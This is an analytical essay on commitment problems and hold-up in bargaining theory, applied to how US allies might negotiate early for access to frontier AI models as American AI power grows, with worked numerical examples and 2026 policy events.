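# Commitment problems and early bargaining between allies and a rising AI leader

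## What are allies bargaining over with a rising AI leader, and why might delay cost them?

A *commitment problem* arises when two parties would both gain from a deal but cannot make it last, because one of them will later have reason to break it and nothing can stop it from doing so. Political scientists developed the idea to explain why rival states go to war when one of them is growing stronger, but it also applies to allies. If artificial intelligence (AI) makes one country far stronger than its allies, they must decide what to ask of it while it still needs them, and how far they can trust it to keep its promises once it no longer does.

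In practice the country is the United States, and the allies are mostly rich democracies such as the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Canada and the members of the European Union. The United States is the *rising leader*, the state whose lead in AI is likely to increase its power over others. Each ally is a *declining ally*, a friendly state whose power relative to the leader is likely to fall, even if its own people grow richer.

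### The companies, the government and the allies

Private American companies own the leading AI models, and for some years foreign governments and firms could buy access much as American ones could. That changed in April 2026, when Anthropic, one of these companies, announced a model called Mythos and kept it off general sale because it was so good at breaking into software. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026), access went to 12 partners, mainly US technology companies and banks, to more than 40 unnamed organisations, and to the US government. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Carnegie Endowment fellow Anton Leicht reports that the first list included no firm or government from outside the United States, and that Washington intervened when Anthropic proposed to widen it.

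Washington has tightened and loosened its control over access several times since. Leicht adds that an executive order gives the US government exclusive use of new frontier models for up to 30 days before their public release. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recounts that an export-control directive in June led Anthropic to temporarily suspend two models for all users. G7 leaders discussed access for "trusted partners" the same month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. In *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, Stanciuc (2026) writes that by the July summit Washington was deciding which allies got the most cyber-capable models.

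Britain then experienced some of this. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British government testers while it made sure that US systems were secure, according to a Reuters story of 25 September in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). By 11 October the administration had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). On these accounts, Washington changed the rule twice in a few weeks.

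An ally is therefore bargaining with two parties that have different interests. The companies want customers and places to put their computers. The government also wants security and a lead over China. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Leicht favoured deals with the companies, since a bargain with Washington can collapse over an unrelated issue. For instance, American negotiators brought food safety standards into work on a UK–US technology agreement. But the government can overrule a company, as it did in June.

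### What each side wants

Allies most want *frontier access*, meaning permission and the practical ability to use the most capable AI models. Forethought, a research group studying the transition to very advanced AI, recommends that they insist on the same commercial terms as US companies and on comparable access for their armed forces. Allies also want continued American military protection and some say in the rules, such as how developers test models before release and what governments may do with them.

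The value of access depends on the *frontier premium*, the gap in usefulness between the best models and cheap or open alternatives. Leicht expects it to be large wherever AI systems compete directly, as in cyberattack and defence or financial trading, because a model there is good enough only if it can match the opponent's. Elsewhere the premium may be small. Brookings points out that near-frontier Chinese models, which anyone can download and run, cost very little to adopt. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, think the contest allies can win is adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies, which requires access to it.

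The AI capabilities at stake in late 2026 are already considerable. Chatham House reported in June that Mythos, which dates from the spring, can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Miles Brundage forecast that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027, in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Five American companies will probably spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI, according to Brookings. In its tender for up to seven large AI computing centres, the EU is offering up to €10 billion of public money and hopes to attract at least €20 billion more from investors.

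Because of those sums, allies bargain for access even though they might prefer to build their own models. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht estimated that a truly competitive joint project would cost about $500 billion over four years, which a coalition of rich democracies could afford but no finance ministry seems likely to approve.

But the allies have things to sell. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon, as well as optics, wafers, specialised materials and the high-bandwidth memory used in AI processors. In *The Future's Not Set*, the Substack writer guywj cites Judith Dada's list of what countries can offer: the lithography firm ASML in the Netherlands, memory in South Korea, chip-making equipment in Japan, energy in Canada and Norway, industrial data in Germany, and talent and security expertise in Britain. Chatham House advises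 countries to pick one or two such niches and trade specialised capabilities for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power.

Allies can also bargain with data-centre sites. AI companies are short of computing capacity, so Leicht proposes in *Cut Off* that allies offer them cheap or dependable power in return for a contractual guarantee of access to frontier AI. Allied markets give less bargaining power than they did with ordinary software. A software firm could serve another million customers at almost no cost, but every additional AI user takes up scarce processors, so Leicht warns allies that being an interested buyer will not give them much bargaining power.

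Finally, Washington wants political support, above all against China. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the AI supply chain, and the first countries to sign with it were Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom (Hudson Institute, 2026). The EU joined in June 2026, hoping for steadier supplies and new business (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Members may eventually have to stay out of other groups. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter under which a signatory could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Nobody outside the department knows whether it will send the letter, but the wording is loose enough to cover a purely allied AI project that has nothing to do with China.

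### A factory built for one buyer

Timing changes the terms of a bargain. For example, a carmaker asks a parts maker to spend its entire savings of 60 on a factory for a part that fits no other car. The parts will be worth 100 to the carmaker, which could instead use a standard part and come out 10 ahead.

An *outside option* is something a party can do without a deal. A party's *secured value* is the payoff it can guarantee itself by taking its best outside option now, minus any cost of doing so. Before building, the parts maker can keep its money, so its secured value is 60, and the carmaker's is 10. The *bargaining surplus* is the total to be divided minus the two secured values, or 100 − (60 + 10) = 30. If the two split the surplus evenly, the carmaker pays 75 and each side gains 15.

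Now suppose the factory has been built and no court will enforce the price. The parts maker could sell the machines for 25 but would pay 5 to remove them, so its secured value has dropped to 20. The surplus has grown to 100 − (20 + 10) = 70, and an even split gives the parts maker 20 + 35 = 55, less than it started with.

A *power shift* is a change over time in what each side could secure for itself without the other's consent. Here, the amount the parts maker could secure has fallen from 60 to 20. The carmaker may have sincerely promised 75, but once the factory exists, it can get the parts for 55. The commitment problem is that a parts maker who sees this coming never builds the factory, so a project that would have left both of them better off does not happen.

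Economists call this kind of exposure "hold-up". *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2016) illustrates it from the buyer's side with a power plant built beside a single coal mine. No contract can cover every impurity the coal might contain, and the mine's owner has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Hart's remedy is for the plant's owner to buy the mine. The US government holds the equivalent right over AI models, but an ally cannot buy the US government, and no court has authority over states to enforce a price.

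Unlike the parts maker, which weakens its bargaining position by building, an ally would lose leverage even if it did nothing, because the leader's models keep improving. Sending chips and hosting data centres may speed up that loss.

### The case for asking now

Forethought starts from an extreme forecast in which American companies develop superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and the United States ends up producing, for example, 99% of world output. Such a country might have a *decisive lead*, an AI advantage large enough to let it get its way against all others and keep doing so. Not everyone believes AI can provide such a lead. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI would undo nuclear deterrence. But the case for early bargaining requires only that the leader will need its allies less in the future than it does now.

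Forethought argues that the United States currently needs its allies because it is unclear whether America or China will reach superintelligence first or win the industrial expansion that follows. While that remains uncertain, the United States has reason to offer something in return for allied chips and diplomatic and military backing. Forethought therefore says allies should help, but should make sure they get continued access to frontier AI and new technology in return. In case this fails, it also calls for the developers of superintelligence to design it to refuse to help the United States crush other countries.

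Forethought warns that allies will have less leverage over this second demand the longer they wait, because the United States will have pulled further ahead economically and militarily. The same reasoning plausibly extends to access. But Forethought also thinks that good access alone might keep allies economically relevant indefinitely, in which case they would lose leverage slowly or perhaps not at all.

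Brookings sees similar urgency for a different reason. As foreign AI platforms spread from offices into factories and infrastructure, they accumulate data, workers get used to them, and switching becomes expensive. Building an alternative takes years, and the first of the EU's new computing centres will probably not run before mid-2028. Leicht worries that if American firms always get new models two months early, they can find the easy savings and discoveries first, and their advantage could compound. In the factory example, these are reasons to expect an ally's secured value to fall.

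Allies may have already missed one chance to bargain. The Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers for the export of advanced AI chips and put EU members in different tiers. Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, found no meaningful public reaction from the affected countries and attributes this to governments not grasping how fast AI was moving. The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, used its money and energy to negotiate a chip deal that those rules would have blocked, and the Trump administration scrapped the rules. This is weak evidence that delay hurts allies, because the European countries that stayed silent were also freed from the tiers. But it suggests that a government that knows what it wants can influence American policy while the terms are still open.

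### Why an early promise may be worth little

Forethought acknowledges that if the allies take the advice and trade chips for access, the United States might change its mind once it has superintelligence, when it may be able to dominate without their support. The larger the coming shift in power, the more the allies need an agreement now, and the freer the leader will be to drop it later. If the shift is small, the allies can wait, and the leader will still have reasons to keep its word.

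Good intentions do not solve the commitment problem. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, assumes that two rival states understand each other's motives perfectly and would both like to avoid a costly fight. The declining state still cannot rely on the rising state's promise, because the rising state will have an incentive to demand more once it can. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears an attack less than the peace it will have to accept later. For an ally, that peace might mean getting AI models a little later each year, at higher prices, and with conditions about trade or China attached. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds that the danger lies in shifts of power that are both large and rapid, which people who expect superintelligence predict. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine the problem for the United States, while allowing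 that AI may never shift the balance of power that far.

Much then depends on when each side delivers, which need not be when they sign. A parts maker that collects the 75 before it starts building has little to fear from the carmaker, although the carmaker must now trust the parts maker. An ally that hands over its equipment, sites and diplomatic backing today, in return for access that Washington will grant year by year, is like a parts maker that builds the factory first and relies on a promise of payment. Refusing to deal doesn't protect the ally either, because its bargaining position weakens whether or not it signs. An early bargain protects the ally to the extent that it collects before the shift in power, or keeps something the leader will still need afterwards.

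## Why can a rising power not promise to hold back later?

The commitment problem is easiest to follow for rivals who might go to war, although non-military versions exist too. Fearon starts from the fact that war is expensive. Suppose two states dispute something worth $100. Either can start a war that will cost each of them $20, and each has an even chance of winning the whole prize. War is then worth $30 to each state (half of $100, minus $20). Any split that gives both sides more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31, is better for both than fighting.

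A deal also exists when the odds are uneven. A state that would win with probability p will accept any share larger than p minus its own cost of fighting, and its rival will concede any share smaller than p plus the rival's cost. A change in the balance of power moves this range of deals up or down but does not eliminate it. Fearon therefore thinks many familiar explanations of war are incomplete. No world government stops states from fighting, and a state may expect to gain from a war, but neither fact explains why the two sides did not agree on the likely result beforehand and avoid the cost of fighting.

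Fearon's argument assumes that leaders would not rather toss a coin for the whole prize than take half, and that the prize can be divided. Powell thinks the argument doesn't need the second assumption. Two states that cannot divide a holy city could hold a lottery for it with the same odds as a war, and both would expect to do better than by fighting. But the loser would still have an army and might refuse to give up the city.

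### Secrets and promises

Fearon finds two main reasons why rational leaders might miss a deal that would suit them both. One is private information. If both states in the $100 dispute are certain of winning, each values war at $80, and no split can satisfy both. They could compare what they know, but each has a reason to mislead the other. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia badly underrated Japan's forces. Japanese leaders were willing to compromise, but the Russians would not have believed boasts of Japan's strength, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have ruined the plan.

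The other reason bargaining can fail is the commitment problem, which remains even when nobody has secrets. Powell illustrates the difference with Britain in 1939. After Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, British leaders grew more confident that he wanted more than they would ever concede, and war became more likely. If uncertainty had been the main cause of the war, the danger should have fallen as they learned what he wanted. Uncertainty still played some part, since Hitler hoped until the last moment that Britain would stay out.

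Inspections and shared intelligence can help with secrets, but they don't help a state that already knows how strong its rival will be in ten years. In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise that it would not push hard enough in the Balkans to endanger Austria-Hungary, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been too plainly unenforceable to be worth proposing. Once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to put up with a more aggressive Russian policy, so Russia would have been tempted to pursue one. Fearon does not think this alone caused the First World War, because the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but it made them more willing to risk war.

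The declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept larger demands, its bargaining power would not fall, and it would have no reason to fight now. But when the time comes, it will do better by giving in than by fighting, and the rising state knows this.

### The most a rising state can credibly offer

Powell worked out how large a power shift has to be before it wrecks a deal. In the basic model, two states divide a stream of benefits worth 1 in each period. They can agree on how to divide today's benefits, but they cannot bind themselves to a division of tomorrow's. Either can fight at any time, which settles the division for good but destroys some of the benefits. One state is rising, so it will be able to get more by fighting tomorrow than by fighting today.

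Both states value a benefit less the later it arrives. A *discount factor* of 0.9 means 1 unit next period is worth 0.9 units now. An endless stream of 1 unit per period, starting now, is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Let δ be the discount factor and V the total value of this stream. Let D be the declining state's secured value today, R the rising state's secured value today, and R′ the rising state's secured value next period.

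To avoid a fight, the rising state must offer the declining state at least D. It can hand over all of today's benefits, which are worth 1. It can also promise a share of everything that comes later, but from next period it will be able to get R′ by fighting, so nobody will believe a promise that leaves it with less than R′. The most it can credibly leave for the other side is V − R′, and because this comes one period later, it is worth δ(V − R′) today. The rising state's best credible offer is therefore:

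1 + δ(V − R′)

The deal fails if D is larger than this. Since V consists of today's benefits plus the discounted value of all later ones, V = 1 + δV, and the condition for failure simplifies to:

D + δR′ > V

In other words, what the declining state can take now and what the rising state can take next period add up to more than there is to divide. Subtracting R and D from both sides gives:

δR′ − R > V − (R + D)

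The left side is the power shift, measured as the increase in what the rising state can secure. The right side is the bargaining surplus. Bargaining fails when the shift is larger than the surplus.

Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, points out that the condition never holds when two parties face the same situation in every period, because what each can secure stays constant. If they care enough about the future, they can then hold each other to their promises by threatening to stop cooperating. Allies that have kept their promises for decades under a stable balance of power therefore have only limited evidence about how they would behave if the balance changed.

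The rising state cannot solve the problem by giving more today, because it has only today's benefits to give. Powell finds the same limit in a model of coups by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. A poor majority governs during a recession, when the rich would lose fairly little by overthrowing it. The majority would like to buy them off with low taxes, but it cannot set taxes below zero, so it has to promise low taxes in later years as well. When the recession ends, the rich would lose too much from a coup, and the majority no longer has a reason to keep its promise. The rich expect this, so they launch the coup during the recession. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell notes that access to loans or foreign aid could ease the problem by letting the weaker side pay more at the start.

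### When waiting is worse than war

Now suppose the rising state would win a war today with probability 0.3, war destroys 20% of all benefits, and the discount factor is 0.9. The winner of a war gets 8 of the original 10. The declining state wins with probability 0.7, so fighting is worth 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 to it and 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 to the rising state. The bargaining surplus is 10 − (5.6 + 2.4) = 2, which is the amount the war would destroy.

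Suppose the rising state's chance of winning will increase by 0.4 next period, to 0.7, and stay there. It could then get 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 by fighting, which leaves at most 4.4 for the declining state. Even if the declining state gets all of today's benefits, waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 4.4 = 4.96 to it. It can get 5.6 by fighting now, so it fights. Both states would have been better off with a permanent split of, for example, 65% for the declining state and 35% for the rising one, worth 6.5 and 3.5. But the rising state would not keep to that split, because by the next period it could get 5.6 by fighting.

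If the rising state's chance of winning increases by only 0.2, to 0.5, it can secure 4 later. The declining state can then get up to 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 by waiting, which is more than 5.6, so it settles.

With these numbers, the dividing line is an increase of about 0.31. For very patient states, whose discount factor is close to 1, it falls to 0.25. Such a state compares what it gains by fighting before the shift instead of after it, which is 0.8 times the increase, with the 0.2 that war destroys. A smaller shift can set off a conflict that destroys less. If fighting destroyed only 5% of the benefits, an increase of little more than 0.05 would be enough.

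But 6.4 is a high estimate of what waiting is worth to the declining state, because it assumes that after the shift the rising state will take only the 4 it could get by fighting and leave everything that peace saves to the other side. That happens in Powell's version because the declining state makes the offers. In Fearon's, the rising state makes the demands and leaves the declining state only what it could get in a war. With equal odds this is also 4, so waiting is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, and the declining state fights. If the two split the savings evenly, like the carmaker and the parts maker, waiting is worth 5.5, still slightly less than the 5.6 the declining state can get by fighting now.

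Powell's condition therefore identifies shifts in power so large that no way of sharing the gains can keep the deal from failing. A smaller shift can also make the deal fail if the stronger side will set the terms afterwards. A declining ally probably has to expect the leader to set the terms, since the ally would be asking for access to models that the leader controls.

### Concessions that shift power themselves

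The discussion so far has assumed that power shifts on its own, as when one economy grows faster than another. But states also bargain over things that make their owner stronger, such as a mountain pass or, in the case of AI, the equipment for making advanced chips. Giving up such a thing weakens the state and invites another demand. It seems to follow that the state should resist even a small first demand.

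*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) shows that two states can avoid war even when the land they bargain over affects their future power. In each period, one state demands a share of the disputed land, and the other accepts or goes to war. The land each state holds determines its chance of winning a war in the next period. As long as a small transfer of land changes those chances only slightly, the two states never fight. The first state demands an amount just small enough that the other would rather accept than fight, then demands a little more in the next period. Fearon calls these "salami tactics".

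For example, suppose that each state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the land, that a war would do the second state damage equal to one full period's benefits, and that the discount factor is 0.9. The first state can then take another 1% of the land in each period. If land had no effect on military strength, it could take 10% at once but nothing after that. Fear of later demands makes the second state give up much less at a time, but if it begins with half the land, it still has none left after 50 periods.

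The process does not always go that far. If a little extra land greatly improves a state's chances in war, the state that starts out weaker loses everything or nearly everything. If land matters less, the concessions shrink and lead to a rough balance that both sides can accept. Neither case leads to war, and economists would call both outcomes efficient because nothing is destroyed in fighting, even though the weaker state may disappear in the first. An ally that gives up its advantages one at a time could likewise end up with very little without ever reaching a point where refusing made sense.

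War becomes possible when a single concession would suddenly make the state that receives it much stronger. Fearon imagines two capitals with a river halfway between them. A state that holds its own bank can defend itself, but an enemy with a foothold on that bank can quickly overrun it. Suppose one state is strong enough to prefer war to the present border. Only more land would satisfy it, but any more would put it across the river, and it could not commit itself to stop there. The other state therefore prefers to fight while it still holds its bank. Finland faced a similar choice in 1939, when it refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have considered necessary to defend Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons for the refusal was that the Finns expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more.

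In Fearon's model, even a small jump in power can lead to war if the states are patient enough. Powell found that this depends on who sets the terms. If the state that has to make the concession also makes the offers, it keeps the benefits that war would have destroyed, so it can accept a larger loss of power without fighting. In that case, if war would destroy 20% of the benefits, only a jump of at least 0.25 can lead to war. By this reasoning, an ally should be most careful about giving up in one step something it will need in every later negotiation, especially if the leader makes the demands.

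### Are real shifts large and fast enough?

A shift of 0.25 in the chance of winning a war is enormous for a single period. In the 2004 article, Powell reports his earlier judgement that differences in economic growth shift military power too slowly to explain wars in this way, though he adds that realistic numbers for such simple models are very hard to choose. In the later essay, he concedes that the required shift may look "substantively suspect". A state that expects to fall behind can usually offset part of the change by spending more on its armed forces and less on other things. Powell considers the direct evidence strongest for legislatures, where an election can transfer power overnight and parties that expect to lose office make their policies hard to repeal.

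The rising state may also be able to make the shift in power smaller. Fearon notes that it can have a reason to limit its new strength, or to transfer some of it, if doing so would prevent an attack. In the traditional European balance of power, a state that gained territory was expected to let others make gains too.

A slow shift in power can also lead to preventive war if it continues for long enough, as Colin Krainin showed in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017). The condition above compares today only with the next period, but a declining state can look further ahead.

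Suppose the rising state's chance of winning goes from 0.3 to 0.7 in eight steps of 0.05, and the discount factor is 0.99. The total value is now 100, and the declining state can get 0.7 × 80 = 56 by fighting today. Each step is far too small to cause a war on its own. After the eighth step, however, the rising state will be able to secure 56, leaving at most 44 for the declining state. Even if the declining state received all of the benefits until then, waiting would be worth only about 48 to it today. Delaying the war does not help either, since each period of delay lowers the value of fighting by 4 and brings in at most 1, so the declining state fights at once.

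The result depends heavily on patience. With a discount factor of 0.9, the declining state could get a deal worth more than 7 over the same eight steps, compared with 5.6 from fighting. A government that thinks mainly about the next election may therefore have no reason to act against a gradual decline, while one that plans for several decades does. An American lead in AI that grew a little every year could thus create the commitment problem for allies even without a sudden leap to superintelligence, provided that the lead kept growing and the allies cared enough about where it would end.

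Powell describes another way that war can start, without any shift in power. Even in peacetime, each side has to keep paying for enough weapons to deter the other. If war would destroy 20% of the two states' resources, and deterrence takes 25% of them every period, at least one of two very patient states will prefer to fight in the hope of ending the expense. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the United States could deter a nuclear-armed Soviet Union, but that paying for this indefinitely might force it to consider starting a war at the best available moment. An ally that tries to protect itself against a stronger partner faces a milder version of this choice, since it has to pay for the protection every year, even if the partner never breaks a promise.

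## Does the logic hold between allies who will not fight each other?

Nobody expects Canada or Japan to attack the United States over access to AI models, but the argument does not require war. War matters in it only because it lets a state secure something without its rival's consent and leaves less for the two to share. Any other action with both effects can take its place, and Powell writes that the power a bargainer uses may be "military, economic, or more generally political".

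### Commitment problems in American legislatures

The best-tested case involves political parties. Suppose two parties compete to govern a state, and each has a favourite programme. Each year, a party gets 1 if only its own programme is in force, 0.7 if both are, and 0 if only the other party's is. If each governs half the time and repeals whatever the other has passed, each averages 0.5 a year. If they leave each other's programmes alone, each gets 0.7 a year once both are in force, and each can enforce this by threatening to start repealing again.

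A party that governs 80% of the time has no such reason for restraint, because it averages 0.8 by repealing. The weaker party knows this, so when it wins an election it may make its programme hard to repeal, even if that also makes the programme rigid and less useful. Powell takes this model from Rui de Figueiredo, who also tested it. A line-item veto, which lets a governor strike single items from a budget, is one way to protect a policy from future legislatures. De Figueiredo found that fiscal conservatives were significantly more likely to propose one when they were politically weak than when they expected to stay in control. With Richard Vanden Bergh, he found that Democrats were more likely to impose fixed procedures on state agencies when they thought their hold on power was temporary.

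Powell doubts how far this evidence applies where institutions are weak. A few seats can shift a great deal of power in a legislature because its rules give the majority special privileges. Governments dealing with each other have no such rules, so it is harder to say what would make power shift that fast between them.

### When investing weakens the investor

Hold-up, the problem of the parts maker with its single-purpose factory, is closely related. Powell compares the two in a simple model of a government deciding whether to invest. The government has 100 to spend, and a project costing 20 would raise next year's total from 100 to 150. Whoever is in power next year will take everything. A government with a 60% chance of staying in power expects to get 30 of the extra 50, so it invests, but one with a 30% chance expects only 15, less than the project's cost, so it does not. Powell calls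 this a purely economic commitment problem because the project has no effect on who holds power.

Now suppose the project does affect power, perhaps by making the opposition easier to organise. The government's chance of survival is 60% without the project and 50% with it. Investing is worth 80 + 0.5 × 150 = 155 to the government, and doing nothing is worth 100 + 0.6 × 100 = 160. The government faces a political commitment problem, because it turns down a project it would have accepted if its chance of survival had stayed at 60%.

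The same reasoning can lead a government to build something wasteful. A project that costs 20 and adds only 10 is a bad investment, but if it raises the chance of survival from 50% to 80%, the government can expect 80 + 0.8 × 110 = 168 by building it, compared with 150 by doing nothing. An ally that pays for a second-rate AI model of its own may be making a similar calculation about its next negotiation.

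Friendly countries have worried about this before. Under the Canada–US Free Trade Agreement, which took effect in 1989, either country could withdraw on six months' notice. Marjorie Bowker, a retired Canadian judge, argued in a widely read pamphlet that once Canadian firms had spent heavily on retooling for the American market, Washington could win concessions by threatening to cancel the agreement. The economist Brian Copeland feared that this threat would also weaken Canada in unrelated disputes, such as those over acid rain and pharmaceutical laws.

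McLaren (1994), in *Size, Sunk Costs, and Judge Bowker's Objection to Free Trade*, modeled the objection. Workers in a small country and a large one must each commit to an industry before the two governments settle their trade policy. If everyone expects a friendly negotiation, workers in the small country crowd into the export industry. Each worker's choice is sensible, but together these choices leave their government desperate for a deal. The small country can end up worse off than if everyone had expected a trade war, or even than if there were no trade at all. When consumers find it hard to replace one good with the other, the large country takes all of the small country's wealth.

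That result doesn't hold if the two economies are different enough and consumers can switch easily between goods, because the ordinary gains from trade then outweigh the loss of bargaining power. McLaren's model also assumes that the small country has nobody else to trade with. But the mechanism fits AI fairly well. A hospital or bank that builds its systems around an American model will think about its own costs, and has no reason to consider how its choice affects the next talks with Washington. McLaren's remedy is for the small country to subsidise the industries that compete with imports, which makes sense only as a way to keep bargaining power.

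### What an ally can do instead of fighting

An ally can build AI infrastructure that duplicates what American companies already offer. It can restrict supplies that the leader needs, but it would lose sales and slow a friendly country's progress. Or it can switch to a worse supplier. In July 2026 the British and American governments tested whether Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, could break into a simulated corporate network. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that it succeeded once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. An ally that relied on such a model for its cyberdefence would be protected from an American cut-off but less well equipped against other threats.

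Allies have already built duplicate satellite navigation systems. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, and after it stopped in 2000 it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Russia revived its system and China built one, and Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars. They conclude that a service the whole world needs will be copied "even among friends" if one state controls it. But Galileo was a mild form of breakdown, since Europeans kept using GPS and the alliance survived. Copying frontier AI would be much more expensive, because a single one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion and its chips soon go out of date.

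*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) also models this kind of waste, beginning with international payment systems, which are more useful the more banks join them. The country that controls the dominant system can threaten to cut others off unless they make concessions. Other governments expect this, so they subsidise home systems and restrict use of the foreign one. In the simplest version of the model, every country cuts itself off completely. All of them would be better off if the dominant country could not apply pressure and nobody had to guard against it. The dominant country loses too, and can gain by binding itself to use less pressure.

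In that model, expecting pressure is enough to cause waste, even if no country grows stronger over time. Allies might therefore duplicate American AI even if the American lead stayed the same. The waste may be small, however. Clayton and colleagues find that a supplier with 95% of a market has far more power over its customers than one with 85%, because the extra 10% supplied by others lets a medium-sized economy buy elsewhere. If AI works the same way, allies could get much of the protection they want from a modest alternative.

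A switch to Chinese AI would also affect the contest between Washington and Beijing. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, Chinese AI is a likely choice for countries that fear losing American models. Powell's models have only two actors, but he notes that the balance between them can shift greatly when a third changes sides. In 30 randomly chosen civil wars, Fearon and David Laitin found that changes in foreign support for one side were associated with the end of the fighting. If an ally changed suppliers, the leader might therefore lose both a customer and some of its advantage over China.

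### An illustrative bargain

The numbers here are invented. An ally and the leader can share benefits worth 1 in each period, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the whole stream is worth 10. The leader could secure 4 today by going its own way. By next period its AI will have improved so much that it could secure 8. The most it can credibly offer the ally is all of today's benefits, plus whatever it will be unable to take later:

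1 + 0.9 × (10 − 8) = 2.8

An ally that could secure 3 on its own walks away from the bargain with that 3, the leader gets 4, and the remaining 3 is lost. The power shift is 0.9 × 8 − 4 = 3.2, which is larger than the bargaining surplus of 10 − (4 + 3) = 3. Both would have preferred a lasting deal that gave the ally 4 and the leader 6, but the leader could get 8 by breaking it in the next period.

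An ally that could secure only 2 accepts, as long as it expects the leader to leave it a little more than 1.1 next period. The power shift is still 3.2, but the surplus is now 4. After the shift, this ally gets at most 2.8, and only about 2 if the leader sets the terms. If the leader's secured value had stayed at 4, the ally could have held out for as much as 6. It has lost more than half of what it might have had, even though the alliance would seem sound to an outsider.

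An ally that could secure less than 1 never has a reason to leave, because the leader can give it that full amount today. The theory therefore predicts breakdown only for allies that could secure at least 1. Allies with poor alternatives will settle for little, even as their position gets worse, so a lack of open conflict between Washington and its weaker allies would not show that they were getting a good deal.

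The example also assumes that the ally's alternative loses value if it waits. Once the leader can secure 8 out of 10, the ally can secure no more than 2, so an ally that could get 3 today will have lost at least a third of that by next period. Winning a preventive war stops the rival's rise, but an ally that builds its own data centres does not stop American models from improving. The ally should leave early only if it would get less by leaving later, for example because its engineers will have moved abroad or the leader will have found a substitute for its equipment. What it builds must also last, because a home-grown system that will be useless in two years is not worth 3 today.

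AI may also increase the total value to be divided, which makes a deal easier. Suppose the leader will be able to secure 8 next period, but the total value still to come will then be 15 instead of 10. The leader's best credible offer becomes 1 + 0.9 × (15 − 8) = 7.3, so an ally that could secure 3 has no need to leave. A leader that grows much richer does not create a commitment problem if its allies will still control enough of the gains.

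### How allies differ from rivals

Most applications of this theory to AI concern rivals, and whether one state might attack another to keep it from reaching superintelligence first. Powell's condition covers any costly alternative, so the mathematics also applies to allies. Other steps are extrapolation. Evidence from American legislatures cannot establish whether AI will let the United States secure far more at its allies' expense, whether the allies' alternatives will worsen, or whether Washington would press its advantage if both happened.

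Allies have more interests in common than rivals do. If the United States wants prosperous and capable friends against China, it has a reason to leave them more than it must. Even a little restraint could be enough to keep an ally from leaving. In the example, if the leader could be relied on to stop at 7.7 instead of 8, its best offer would rise from 2.8 to about 3.1, and the ally that could secure 3 would stay. But shared interests also weaken the ally's threats, because a European government that withheld chip-making equipment would slow the United States in a race that the government probably wants China to lose.

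Some indirect evidence suggests that friendly states worry less about hold-up. Allison Carnegie's *States Held Hostage* (2014) found that the World Trade Organization increased trade most between politically dissimilar states. Membership also increased fixed investment and trade in goods that depend heavily on contracts, as one would expect if membership reassured investors that foreign governments would not exploit them. The smaller effect among similar states suggests that they had less to fear. However, Carnegie's dissimilar pairs include states with unequal capabilities, and AI could make the United States and its allies more unequal even if they stay democratic and allied. Allies also have no comparable organisation to enforce promises about AI access.

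Allies also deal with each other repeatedly on trade, intelligence and military bases, so a leader that cheated one of them could expect the others to retaliate, as long as they could still hurt it enough to matter. An ally that can no longer do this is like the party that governs only 20% of the time, whose rival has little to fear from repealing its programmes.

Domestic politics can break a promise even if the balance of power does not change. The Trump administration rescinded the Biden administration's tiers for chip exports about four months after their publication. An ally must therefore consider future American governments as well as the current one, because a president who means to keep a bargain cannot guarantee that the next one will. The ally's own voters also affect bargaining. In 1911 the Canadian prime minister Wilfrid Laurier lost an election on a platform of freer trade with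 the United States. McLaren reports that comprehensive trade talks were taboo for Canadian politicians until the 1980s, and suggests that such a taboo can act as a commitment never to negotiate. Likewise, a government whose voters would punish it for a humiliating deal might refuse terms that it should accept under the simple model, and an AI leader that knew this might offer better ones.

The commitment problem can persist between allies, even though an ally that gets a bad bargain over AI will usually survive it and a state that loses a war can disappear. The alternatives to a deal are also less damaging than war, so a smaller shift in power can cause bargaining to break down. Unlike going to war, duplicating an ally's AI infrastructure is easy to do a little at a time. The theory therefore suggests that allies will suffer many small losses, such as redundant data centres and restrictions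 on foreign suppliers, more than a single rupture.

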